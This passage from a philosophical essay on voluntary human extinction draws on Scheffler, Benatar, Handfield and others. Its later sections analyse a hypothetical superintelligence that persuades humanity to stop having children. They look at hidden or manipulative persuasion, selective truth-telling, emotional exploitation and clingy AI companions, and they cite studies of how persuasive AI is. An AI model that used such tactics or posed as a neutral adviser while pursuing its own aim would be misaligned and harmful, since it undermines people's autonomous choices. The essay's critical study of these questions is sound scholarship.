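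Machines could perhaps grow the food and nurse the old, but they would be less help with loneliness. Scheffler observes that few of us hope to outlive all our friends and loved ones. People take comfort in the thought that others will remember them and carry on, which makes dying a little like having to leave a party early. The last survivor of the final generation would outlive everyone else and die without that comfort.

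Torres's "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis" is that Going Extinct may cause suffering that other disasters usually don't. For example, people facing extinction couldn't comfort each other by saying that it's not the end of the world. The idea is at least as old as Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), whose narrator is left alone after a plague. A voluntary ending need not be a catastrophe, but its last people would also lack some usual consolations, such as grandchildren or a pupil who will take over their work. Equivalence theorists can accept the thesis, as Torres does, and add this suffering to *G*.

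### Would anything still matter?

Scheffler thinks knowing extinction was coming would do more than sadden people. He asks us to imagine that we will each live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He also considers a case much closer to a voluntary ending, P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. No one in this world has to die early, yet people lose interest in almost everything, even sex. The British government sets up porn shops to revive their desire in case the infertility is only temporary.

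Scheffler conjectures that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He calls this the "afterlife conjecture", using "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death.

Some activities are obviously vulnerable. Engineers who work on earthquake safety do so largely for people who are not yet born, and people who keep up a tradition want someone to hand it on to. Scheffler suggests that reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might suffer too, because we understand these pleasures as parts of a life that has a place in a longer human history. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* also allows that the demoralisation might extend to simple pleasures that don't point to anything beyond themselves. Scheffler does think that people would still want relief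 from severe pain and that friendship would probably remain important. Games would survive as well, since their goals, such as building a hotel in Monopoly, never mattered outside the game.

The evidence for all this is thin. Scheffler says that he is speculating, and that James's speculations have only the authority of someone who has thought seriously about the subject and wants to tell a plausible story. He argues that the conjecture is plausible, then stipulates that it is true. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that both of Scheffler's scenarios might preserve value and meaning.

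Scheffler grants that people would despair partly because they feared a miserable old age, but he finds it incredible that caregiver robots would be enough to make everyone calm about the end of humanity. James's characters began life assuming that humanity would go on, so their despair might instead come from disappointed expectations, and people who had always known they would be the last might mind no more than we mind being mortal. Scheffler doubts this too, and thinks it at least as plausible that such people would lack confidence in their activities from the beginning.

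His answer is hard to assess, but distance in time must make some difference. We already know that humanity will end, and hardly anyone has given up projects such as composing or cooking because of it. Handfield notes Scheffler's hint that our projects need an endless line of successors. Handfield himself assumes that they need to continue only for a substantial but finite period after our deaths. If that period is 300 years, an abrupt end to births would affect all 8.2 billion people alive. The slow decline would affect only the last ten generations, about 12,000 people in total.

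The conjecture is also hard to apply to a voluntary ending because infertility is a misfortune, whereas people in a voluntary ending choose to be childless. Those who would find life pointless without successors have a strong motive to have children, or to persuade others to. So if a whole population knowingly chose to die out, the conjecture would probably be false of most of its members. But they might misjudge how they would feel, as people sometimes do when they look forward to retirement. And in a slow decline, perhaps nobody would face the question until it was too late to change course.

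Even a contented population might be worse off than it realises. Scheffler separates the claim that our activities would *seem* less valuable without successors from the claim that they would *be* less valuable. Suppose we have lost heart because humanity is about to end, and someone offers us a drug that will make us believe, falsely, that it will continue. He thinks we would expect the drug to make our work seem worthwhile without making it so. This suggests that we take the value of our work to depend on whether there really will be successors. If we are right about that, a contented last generation overrates much of what it does, and *G* is above zero even though no one feels distress.

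Scheffler doesn't claim to have shown that we are right. He thinks it implausible that cancer research would keep all its value if humanity were about to disappear, but he is less certain about intellectual work. In a voluntary ending, even the value of cancer research is debatable. A cure would benefit far fewer people, but there would be no future patients to go without it. A researcher who wanted above all to prevent suffering would have less left to do, but would not have failed.

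### A few more people, to ease the end

If everyone stopped having children at once, no one would be born into a dying world, but billions of people would be the last generation. Benatar considers what he calls phased extinction, in which people first have some more children so that fewer people are eventually last. He compares an immediate stop with having children at about 75 percent of the replacement rate. The extra people would also make the lives of those already alive less bad.

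Since Benatar thinks that every birth seriously harms the person born, phased extinction harms some people in order to help others. He puts no figures on these harms, but a simple sum shows how much worse it would have to be to live in the last generation. Let *h* be the harm in an ordinary life, *f* the harm in a life in the last generation, and *N* the number of people alive now. If they stop at once, the total harm is *N* × *f*. If they have one more generation, three quarters as large, which then stops, the total is

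(*N* × *h*) + (0.75 × *N* × *f*)

The extra generation reduces the total only if *f* is more than four times *h*. Suppose eight people are alive and *h* is 10. If *f* is 25, the total is 200 for stopping at once and 230 for waiting. If *f* is 50, the total is 400 for stopping at once and 380 for waiting. Adding further generations at the same rate doesn't change the condition.

A steeper reduction is easier to justify by this method. If the new generation is a quarter as large, *f* has to exceed *h* by just a third. But that leaves very few young people to look after the old, so the lives in between are no longer ordinary. Benatar leaves open whether phased extinction would reduce the total harm.

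Even if it did, creating people, and so harming them, to make our own lives less bad might be wrong because it could treat them as mere means. Benatar considers whether people might have a right not to be brought into existence. If that right were absolute, no benefit to the living could justify a birth, while a weaker right would require the benefit to be much greater than the harm. He does not say how strong the right would be, but he denies that ordinary parents can justify having children this way now, when the population is not collapsing.

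Phased extinction causes less trouble for an equivalence theorist who thinks ordinary lives are worth living. Parents have often had children partly to have someone to look after them in old age, and few people think this motive wrongs a child who has a good life. The difficulty returns near the end, when the new people will grow old with nobody after them and have the same reason to want one more generation as their parents had. Benatar worries about this regress and insists that any new generations must be part of a plan to reduce the population to zero.

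### When to stop

Handfield thinks the wish for one more generation comes from the most powerful sort of reason that people have to prolong the species. He treats the welfare of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, as the sum of two quantities:

*w*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*) = *p*<sub>*i*</sub> + *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*n*)

Here *p* stands for private goods, which people produce and enjoy within their own generation, and *s* stands for shared goods, which they receive when later generations carry on their projects. A generation can therefore benefit from having successors.

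Suppose the present generation has private goods worth 10 and would gain shared goods worth 5 from one more generation. If it stops now, total welfare from here on is 10. If it continues, its own welfare rises to 15. If the next generation, which will be the last, has private goods worth 10, the total is 25. But if conditions are so terrible that the next generation's private goods are worth −20, the total is −5. The present generation still gains 5 by having children, although it would be better overall if it had none. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict.

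He describes the final generations' reasons to continue as partial, because they depend on those people's own projects and attachments, whereas impartial reasons do not depend on anyone's place in history. To make the case for survival as strong as possible, he assumes that sufficiently good lives make the world better, so that impartial reasons may favour continuing for a very long time. But he is almost certain that they will eventually favour stopping, if humanity lasts long enough. The Sun will engulf the Earth in about five billion years, and the Earth will be too hot to live on for millions of years before that. Any similar solar system that people moved to would have the same problem. Nearer dangers, such as climate change or nuclear war, don't yet give us an impartial reason to stop, because later generations might recover and flourish.

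Handfield thinks extinction might even be compulsory at that point, if creating wretched people harms them and we may not harm innocent people to benefit ourselves. He also warns that people may be slow to recognise that this point has come, because their own hopes will give them a motive not to.

He doesn't think a longer history is better in itself. He compares a population about the size of New York's that dies out quickly with one the size of Swindon, an English town, that lasts far longer. If both contain the same number of equally good lives, he sees no reason to prefer either. So the extra 1,400 years or so of the slow decline would be valuable only for what happened in them. They might even detract from humanity's record, if what matters is how great its achievements are. Handfield cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who says many of us think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have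 been better without his last fights. Someone who agrees might prefer humanity to end before it became too small to do physics.

Handfield briefly considers the opposite conflict, in which living people have reason to stop even though the next generation would flourish. He finds it less plausible, because the example he imagines involves successors with such hateful practices that they would hardly count as our cultural descendants. But a population that has lost interest in its successors comes close to this conflict even if its successors would not be hateful. It would gain little from another generation, though that generation's own lives might be excellent. Anyone who thinks good lives improve the world has an impartial reason to want such a population to continue. An equivalence theorist lacks that reason, so she can say little in favour of continuing once the living no longer care about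 having successors.

### How often would it be harmless?

An equivalence theorist would almost never call a real childless ending harmless. The best candidate for a harmless ending is a decline so gradual that few people mind it, in which machines care for the last few thousand people, who are content to be last. Even then, someone would probably die alone. An abrupt end to births would be far worse, and with today's population it would be hard to call it anything but a disaster.

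But an equivalence theorist can compare endings. She should count only the harm that the decline adds, since people in growing populations also fall ill and grieve. Some generation has to be last, as Lenman pointed out, so it is much better for it to contain about 150 people, as it might after a slow decline, than several billion. She could reasonably regard a long, voluntary decline in which people were well cared for as one of the least bad ways for humanity to end, even if it caused a little harm.

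So although she doesn't regret the people who are never born, she has good reason to care how quickly the birth rate falls. By her own standard, a fall to zero within a few years would be dreadful, while an average of one and a half children per woman, kept up for centuries, might do very little harm until near the end.

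## An AI that persuades humanity to stop having children

A slow fall in the birth rate could end humanity without anyone intending it. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, imagines a faster ending in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, convinces everyone that Benatar's asymmetry is true. People conclude that every birth is a net harm and that having children is wrong, so they stop having them, and after about 120 years no one is left.

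Torres calls this scenario unlikely but not impossible, and slightly less plausible than one in which the AI attacks people with drones and engineered viruses. The AI would have to persuade almost everyone, since a small number of holdouts could keep humanity going. But Torres, who is sceptical of predictions that AI will kill everyone, uses the scenario only to show what each view of extinction implies.

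### Metzinger's benevolent machine

Torres notes a resemblance to an earlier thought experiment by a German philosopher. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, supposes that people have built a superintelligence that surpasses them in moral reasoning as well as in science, and that they acknowledge this. It is altruistic and fully respects the values they gave it. It also understands human minds better than people do, including the biases that evolution put there. It reasons roughly as follows:

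1. One of people's highest values is to maximise happiness in all sentient beings.
2. Biological creatures almost never have lives in which the good outweighs the bad, or even equals it. They fail to notice because evolution has made them deceive themselves.
3. Suffering is not just the negative of happiness. It comes with an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control, which is partly why people think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier.
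4. People's own values therefore imply a still higher one, which is to minimise suffering.
5. No one can suffer from not existing.
6. So non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

The machine also knows that people can't accept this, because they have an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to stay alive. It decides to act benevolently. Metzinger doesn't say exactly what it does next, though he later imagines it gently trying to convince people to end biological life on Earth peacefully.

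He claims only that a superior moral reasoner could conceivably become an anti-natalist for purely ethical reasons. He says the scenario is not a prediction, and he gives it no probability. The machine tries to make people's existing moral intuitions consistent, so he doesn't assume that there are moral facts for it to discover. He also doesn't suggest that anti-natalism would justify killing anyone.

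The argument has weak points even if the machine is right about how bad lives are. Someone can think suffering is more urgent than happiness without thinking happiness hardly counts, so the third step doesn't give the fourth enough support. The last step faces a difficulty familiar from Benatar's work, because beings who never exist have no interests that non-existence could serve.

Metzinger points out that the second step might be false, or that people might be able to make it false. The superintelligence could perhaps redesign human brains so that people's lives were good on balance. This seems to me a serious problem for the machine's argument, because a superintelligence that could persuade everyone to stop having children might also be able to remove much of the misery that was its reason for persuading them. The same reply works less well against Benatar's asymmetry, which counts against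 creating any life that contains some pain, however good the life is. Metzinger adds that wild animals would go on suffering even if all humans became contented vegans, but those animals wouldn't be helped if humans stopped having children either.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor (2017) doubts that there is a single correct way to teach a machine ethics. If its makers told it to infer people's values from their actual choices, it could never conclude that those choices were biased. If they told it to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it would still have to choose among many ways of making them consistent. Whether it became an anti-natalist would therefore depend heavily on its makers' initial decisions.

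Gloor suggests that people might accept such a machine if it could eventually persuade them, by argument and "without trickery", that its conclusion followed from what they cared about on reflection. Metzinger's machine would fail this test, since he expects most people to reject its conclusion however good its arguments, and to declare war on it. In Torres's version everyone is convinced, which makes a voluntary ending possible.

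### Three verdicts

According to Torres, an equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection if the AI persuaded people with "genuinely good philosophical arguments" and no one coerced them, because nothing bad would happen in Going Extinct. This assumes that the last generation would be all right. A superintelligence could perhaps run the farms and hospitals once everyone had grown old, but it might find it harder to comfort people it had convinced that their own births were a harm.

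Further-loss theorists would call the same ending very bad, though perhaps less bad than a massacre. If *L* is large because future people will never live or science will be left unfinished, it is just as large when people choose this ending after hearing a clever argument.

Torres thinks most pro-extinctionists would call this ending very good, especially if the AI did little environmental damage. Knutsson finds "very good" too strong. Häyry and Sukenick would welcome the result but reject the argument that produced it.

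### Manipulation and good arguments

The equivalence verdict covers only one version of Torres's scenario, and not obviously the likelier one. The verdict concerns an AI that uses genuinely good arguments. Torres introduces the AI's power as "social manipulation", a term from Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence, and an AI that excelled at manipulation would not need good arguments.

It is less clear what an equivalence theorist should say about the manipulative version. Torres defines equivalence views by two harms, suffering and involuntary early death, and a skilful manipulator might cause neither. People would live out their lives, childless and content. To call this bad, an equivalence theorist has to add to the list of things that can go wrong in Going Extinct, for instance by including the loss of control over one's own decisions. Alternatively, she could say that the manipulation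 wronged people without making the outcome worse. A contractualist can say this easily, since manipulating everyone resembles Finneron-Burns's case of secretly sterilising them. (If an AI is not the sort of thing that can act wrongly, the complaint would be against whoever built or released it.)

Even the version in which the AI argues honestly is awkward for an equivalence theorist. If the case for Benatar's conclusion were sound and extended to the value of the world, *L* would be negative and her view would be false. So she must think the AI has convinced everyone of something untrue. Some couples who would have loved to have children will have decided against it because they wrongly believed that being born would harm the children. They may never regret it, but if welfare depends on more than how people feel, their lives have gone worse. Her lack of objection is easier to understand if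 the AI leaves people uninterested in parenthood than if it convinces them that parenthood is forbidden.

### Would humanity be extinct?

When the last person dies, the AI might still be running. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but on some definitions humanity would not be.

Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Torres points out that a superintelligence would fit this definition, and that humanity would not be extinct while even one instance of it, such as the AI, remained. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. Finneron-Burns, whose definition requires human bodies, thinks humanity would have ended even if machines could do everything people do.

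| Definition | What the AI would have to be | Could it qualify if it felt nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Intelligent life that originated on Earth | Yes, if it counts as life |
| Greaves and MacAskill | Our descendant, with a moral status comparable to ours | Only if moral status doesn't require feeling |
| Ord | A moral agent that we gave rise to | Perhaps, if it could respond to moral reasons |
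| Finneron-Burns | Nothing would be enough without human bodies | No |

A definition of "humanity" does not settle whether anything valuable has been lost. Bostrom's concept of an existential catastrophe covers both the destruction of intelligent life and the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. If a machine sat alone for a million years counting grains of sand, "humanity" might still exist by definition, but Bostrom could still call that future a catastrophe.

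How people define "human extinction" affects what they mean when they agree that it should be avoided. Torres observes that one person may want to preserve *Homo sapiens* while another is working to replace it with something better. Torres (2025) adds in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that different meanings of the term can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future would be best.

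When discussing the further-loss verdict, Torres avoids this complication by considering only an AI with no moral value of its own. That simplification is reasonable for an AI that kills everyone in pursuit of some arbitrary goal, but more questionable for Metzinger's machine, which would be a good candidate for a moral agent in Ord's sense.

### Artificial successors

Lavazza and Vilaça argue in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational, and that we should try to prevent their extinction. But if a threat such as climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, and developed slowly enough to leave time, they think people should try to save part of this value by creating artificial successors.

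Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot learns to imitate a sick girl so that it can take her place if she dies. The successors would be humanoid robots, some of them modelled on particular people. They would learn a person's character and habits by observation and receive memories as stories, images and sounds. Lavazza and Vilaça distinguish this from uploading the contents of a mind in their reply to a critic, *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024). They suggest letting a machine-learning system choose which human traits to pass on, because people would probably disagree.

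Lavazza and Vilaça would prefer conscious successors, but think that even unconscious ones would preserve some value. Such robots could keep acquiring knowledge and treat one another well, even without moral motives in the usual sense. They might also restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that achievements are worth much if no one experiences them. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, even if we could play the piano brilliantly. His objection seems strong against the value of the robots' own activities, but it doesn't apply to their plan to restart life, since the resulting beings would be conscious. However, an AI that had sincerely persuaded humanity to stop having children would be unlikely to adopt that plan.

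Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might itself be a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it. Erler thinks this unlikely if the AI is a tool that pursues some badly specified goal, such as giving everyone cancer to speed up the search for a cure. An AI that wins moral arguments seems a more promising successor, but it could understand human values well enough to argue about them without sharing them or feeling anything.

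None of this gives people a reason to stop having children. Lavazza and Vilaça's argument begins with an extinction that people cannot prevent, whereas Torres's population could change its mind while some of its members were still young enough to have children. *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (Lavazza and Vilaça 2024) says that efforts to avoid extinction are compatible with its approach. So the argument could support leaving heirs if a population had already decided to die out, but it could not support deciding to die out because heirs were available. Derek Shiller does defend something like that decision. In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, he says that if artificial beings would have much better lives than ours, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and use the resources for them.

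Torres objects to the "digital eugenics" that Lavazza and Vilaça explore in their paper. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) replies that the label is unfair because he and Lavazza proposed successors only for a humanity that was already doomed. He is right about that, but in their joint paper they also discuss filtering out antisocial traits and ask whether criminals should be excluded from replication, which may be what Torres had in mind.

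Vilaça also complains that Torres reviewed too little of the literature and relied on an imagined superintelligence without evidence that one is likely. He draws on a worry in Agar and Vilaça's *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats* (2025) that dramatic threats like Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, distract people from climate change. This is a reason not to spend too much time on the scenario, but Vilaça does not dispute Torres's account of what each view implies about it.

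### What the AI's survival would change

If the AI was conscious and missed us, an equivalence theorist could no longer say that nobody would suffer from humanity's absence. She can restrict her view to what extinction does to human beings, as she can with animals, and then the AI's survival makes no difference to *L*. She wouldn't need this restriction for an AI that felt nothing.

For further-loss theorists, the AI's survival could matter enormously. On the Total View, it could make up for the missing people if it had enough welfare. To match the loss on Sagan's figures, a single artificial mind that lasted as long as humanity would have would need as much welfare each year as 5 billion people. The AI could reach that total more easily by creating billions of happy copies of itself. But if it sincerely accepted Benatar's asymmetry, it would believe that creating a conscious mind harms that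 mind unless its life is entirely free of pain. Someone who holds the Total View might therefore expect a better outcome from an AI that didn't believe its own argument.

Other further losses would depend on what the AI was like and what it did. It could finish Knutzen's scientific project, though it is debatable whether a machine would belong to the same team as Newton. It could maintain the museums, which Torres expects to fall into disrepair without us. Günther Anders feared that extinction would bring a "second death" to everyone who had ever lived, because no one would remember them. An AI with access to all our records might prevent this, if storing facts about people counts as remembering them. Frick could accept that the AI preserved our capacity for art and reasoning, but the bond between human parents and children would be gone.

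Pro-extinctionists disagree about which sort of AI should remain. Benatar would probably regret the creation of a conscious AI, but he would not object to one that felt nothing, at least for the AI's own sake. An environmentalist would care more about how much land and energy the AI used. Metzinger thinks a fully rational superintelligence would have no difficulty ending its own existence if it saw good reason to, because it would lack our existence bias. If it did so after the last person died, and left no other artificial minds, final extinction would result.

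The AI might decide to stay after humanity died out because of the animals. The nineteenth-century pessimist Eduard von Hartmann thought humanity should keep developing science until it found a way to end all life in the universe. By his reasoning, if humans only let themselves die out, they would leave that task unfinished, and a superintelligence could take it over. An AI that accepted Benatar's asymmetry would also have a reason to prevent animal births. But it couldn't persuade animals to stop breeding, so it would have to sterilise them or keep them apart.

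## Whether people persuaded by an AI choose freely

If an AI persuaded humanity to stop having children, the resulting extinction would be voluntary only if people decided freely. Whether they did would depend on how the AI persuaded them, because people respond to flattery, fear and nagging as well as to reasons.

### Reasoning with people and manipulating them

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as open about its aims. The persuader offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the listener room to think, so she changes her mind only if the case holds up when she examines it. A manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens her ability to reason, while someone who coerces her takes away her options.

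Philosophers disagree about what it means to bypass someone's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several accounts. On one, manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. This account would exclude most guilt trips, because a person who gives in to one has usually thought about it a good deal.

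Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their account covers an AI that poses as a neutral adviser while working to lower the birth rate. But it seems to miss open pressure, such as a teenager nagging his parents for a phone.

A third account treats manipulation as trickery. According to Robert Noggle's early version, a manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or a habit of attending to the wrong things. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential one but rejects it. Supporters of the account disagree about whether the belief has to be false or the manipulator only has to think it is, which matters if an AI sincerely believes a bad argument.

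Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out nagging and emotional blackmail. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed a broader definition, on which manipulators either deceive people or play on their weaknesses. It covers more cases but doesn't explain what deceiving and nagging have in common. Michael Klenk suggests that manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever works without regard to whether it shows people a good reason. This could apply to a machine that doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

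Sarah Buss points out that people who have fallen for a manipulator still make their own choices, but medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent. If a surgeon frightens a patient into an operation by exaggerating the risks of waiting, the patient's signature isn't enough to show valid consent. It would be odd to apply a lower standard of consent to a decision to end humanity than to a decision to have surgery.

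### How persuasive AI already is

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models about politics. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted about nine minutes. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points.

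The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, but the most persuasive settings also produced less accurate claims. Models in those settings made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of fewer than six claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. But the false claims may not be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

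*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade didn't know whether they were talking to an AI or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did.

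Forty-three of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

In a fundraising test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

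Most of the persuasive effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. More of the effect remained over shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgements that were still detectable after two weeks, though it had only about 50 participants. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports an effect one to two months later in some analyses but not in others.

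### From an opinion to a decision about children

These results are far from showing that an AI could persuade humanity to stop having children. Someone who moves from 40 to 53 on a scale has given up nothing, and nobody in the fundraising test could give more than a pound. A person who decides against having children may give up what she wants most, and may have to stick to the decision for twenty years while her partner and parents argue against it.

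Convincing people may not change what they do, either. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI models to urge British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the approaches that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. So a strong argument for Benatar's asymmetry might convince a couple without stopping them from trying to have a child.

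In Torres's scenario, AI must also persuade almost everyone. In the contest with human experts, 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. If each round of conversations about having children permanently persuaded 48 percent of those still unconvinced, only about 90 of 8.2 billion people would remain unconvinced after 28 rounds. In reality, the people left after each round would be harder to persuade, and many of those persuaded would return to their earlier view.

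A slow decline requires much less. If women have 2.1 children on average, an AI could bring the average down to 1.5 by persuading six women in ten to have one child fewer. It could concentrate on people who were already undecided about having a child. The petition conversations likewise worked best on people who were already sympathetic. But the AI, or its successors, would have to keep this up for centuries.

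### A sound argument, openly made

Suppose an AI publishes a sound argument against having children, admits that it hopes to end births and answers every objection. On none of these accounts is this manipulation. Even if the AI kept arguing after people had asked it to stop, it would be a nuisance, not a manipulator. If people understand the argument and act on it, the ending is voluntary. An equivalence theorist would call it harmless, provided the last generation was well looked after. (This assumes that the AI argues only that couples would be happier without children, not that an empty world would be better, which she has to deny.)

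Many people would probably accept the conclusion because the AI is usually right. Their decision could still be free, since people reasonably trust doctors about drugs they don't understand. But their trust has to be deserved, and it is hard to check an adviser that makes about 37 factual claims in a quarter of an hour, as the AI did against the debaters. Trust can also become pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it to stay on good terms with his doctor. People who gave up having children to avoid disappointing an AI would be in a similar position.

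### Nothing but the truth

An AI could also mislead people without saying anything false. For example, if a couple asked it whether to have a child, it could tell them about sleepless nights, the cost of housing and the chance of childhood leukaemia, and leave out everything that makes parents glad they had children.

The couple may reason carefully about what they hear, so the AI hasn't bypassed their reason. Whether its influence is hidden depends on what they think it is doing. If it has told them it is arguing one side, like a barrister, they can allow for that and look for the other side. If they think they are getting impartial advice, they will probably conclude that there is little to be said for parenthood, and the AI will have tricked them into a false belief using only true statements.

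The ending would therefore be voluntary if the AI declared its side and people could easily hear the opposing case, but not if it passed for a neutral adviser. By the equivalence theorist's standard, the selective version does not harm couples who would have decided the same way with all the facts, but other couples lose children they would have chosen to have. Living people bear that loss, so it belongs in *G*.

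A rule that AI must say only true things would give people some protection. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports experiments in which models that were free to lie could substantially raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling the models to say only accurate things made them much worse at raising it. The rule would probably protect people less from an AI that argued against having a child, because many true facts support that case, while true facts that support a conspiracy theory are presumably scarce.

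### A different appeal for each person

Suppose the AI tells a man whose father was violent that he would be violent too. It shows pictures of floods to a woman who worries about the climate, and it reminds another woman, whose brother is severely disabled, how exhausted their mother looks.

Appealing to emotion is not always manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking can be fair even if smokers learn nothing new from them, and following the Golden Rule involves imagining how it would feel to be treated the same way. On the trickery account, whether an appeal is manipulative depends on whether the emotion fits the situation. If the brother's condition is hereditary, his sister has good reason to dwell on her mother's exhaustion. If the man is no more likely than anyone else to hurt a child, the AI has exploited his fear.

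An AI can give different people different reasons without manipulating them, as good teachers do. The problem arises when the AI will use any reason that works. Claudia Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad one will do as well as a good one. To the extent that people stopped having children because an AI manipulated them in this way, humanity's end would not be voluntary.

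If everyone died content, an equivalence theorist could call this ending harmful only if she counted people's loss of control over their own decisions as part of Going Extinct. Akbulut and colleagues give her a reason to do so. They distinguish the harmful *outcomes* of manipulation, which may or may not follow, from the harm in its *process*, which is always present because manipulation doesn't respect people's ability to decide for themselves.

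Tailored appeals may be less powerful than people fear. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, and never by more than one point. Other researchers have found larger effects. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) points out that generative models have made tailoring far cheaper and can adapt their appeals during a conversation, so even a small advantage might add up over billions of people. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it persuaded.

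### Companions

An AI could also reduce births without mentioning children. Suppose a company that only wants to sell subscriptions offers AI companions that are patient, funny and always available. Many users stop looking for partners, the birth rate falls and stays low, and after some centuries no one is left.

It is debatable whether anyone has manipulated these people. A program that tries out different behaviours and keeps whatever holds users' attention may end up with tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say manipulation requires no intention, while others say machines manipulate only in a looser sense. It may also be enough for manipulation that the designers took too little care to prevent such tactics. It seems fair to call it emotional blackmail when an AI companion sulks every time its user mentions a date, even if no one planned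 it. But a companion that is simply good company influences people's choices in much the same way as a good television series does.

Humanity's end would be as voluntary as in the slow decline, where nobody chooses the result, if the AI companions were good company and didn't sulk. But if they did sulk, many of the choices would not be free, even though nobody was trying to end humanity.

An equivalence theorist would have to ask how people's lives went. Users who never wanted a family and enjoyed their companions would have lost nothing. Others might keep meaning to start a family until it was too late. People without a companion could also suffer. A woman who wants a husband and children may find that most of the men she meets are happy at home with their companions. Like the women who turned down the suitor in the earlier example, these men wrong no one, but she is worse off. So the equivalence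 theorist could call this ending harmless only if very few people were in her position.

### If the argument is wrong

Suppose the AI convinces everyone that having children is wrong, but its argument contains a mistake that nobody notices. Many people who badly wanted children decide not to have any.

If the AI knew its argument was mistaken, it manipulated the people it persuaded by passing off a bad reason as a good one. If it believed the argument and had checked it carefully, it seems better to say that everyone made the same mistake. A woman whose doctor sincerely but wrongly tells her that a pregnancy would kill her has not been forced or tricked, but few people would say that she simply chose to be childless. An ending that depended on the AI's argument would be voluntary only in the sense that nobody was coerced. It would fail Scanlon's test, which requires an informed choice.

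The equivalence theorist can object to this ending without mentioning the children who were never born. On the deprivation account, if a woman's life would have been worth 80 with children and is worth 70 without them, the false argument has deprived her of 10, even if she dies believing it. If a billion people each lose 10, the total loss is 10 billion. A woman who dies at forty instead of eighty loses 40 on the same scale, so the argument would do as much harm as 250 million such deaths. The real figure might be much smaller, because not everyone who wants children would be better off with them.

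In the conspiracy experiments, corrections reversed the effect of the AI's falsehoods, but here a correction could come too late. If someone found the flaw after ten years without births, many people could still have the children they wanted. After fifty years hardly anyone could, and the discovery would mainly cause grief. An equivalence theorist who counted only suffering would then have a reason to conceal the flaw, which is another reason for her to count being misled as a harm in itself.

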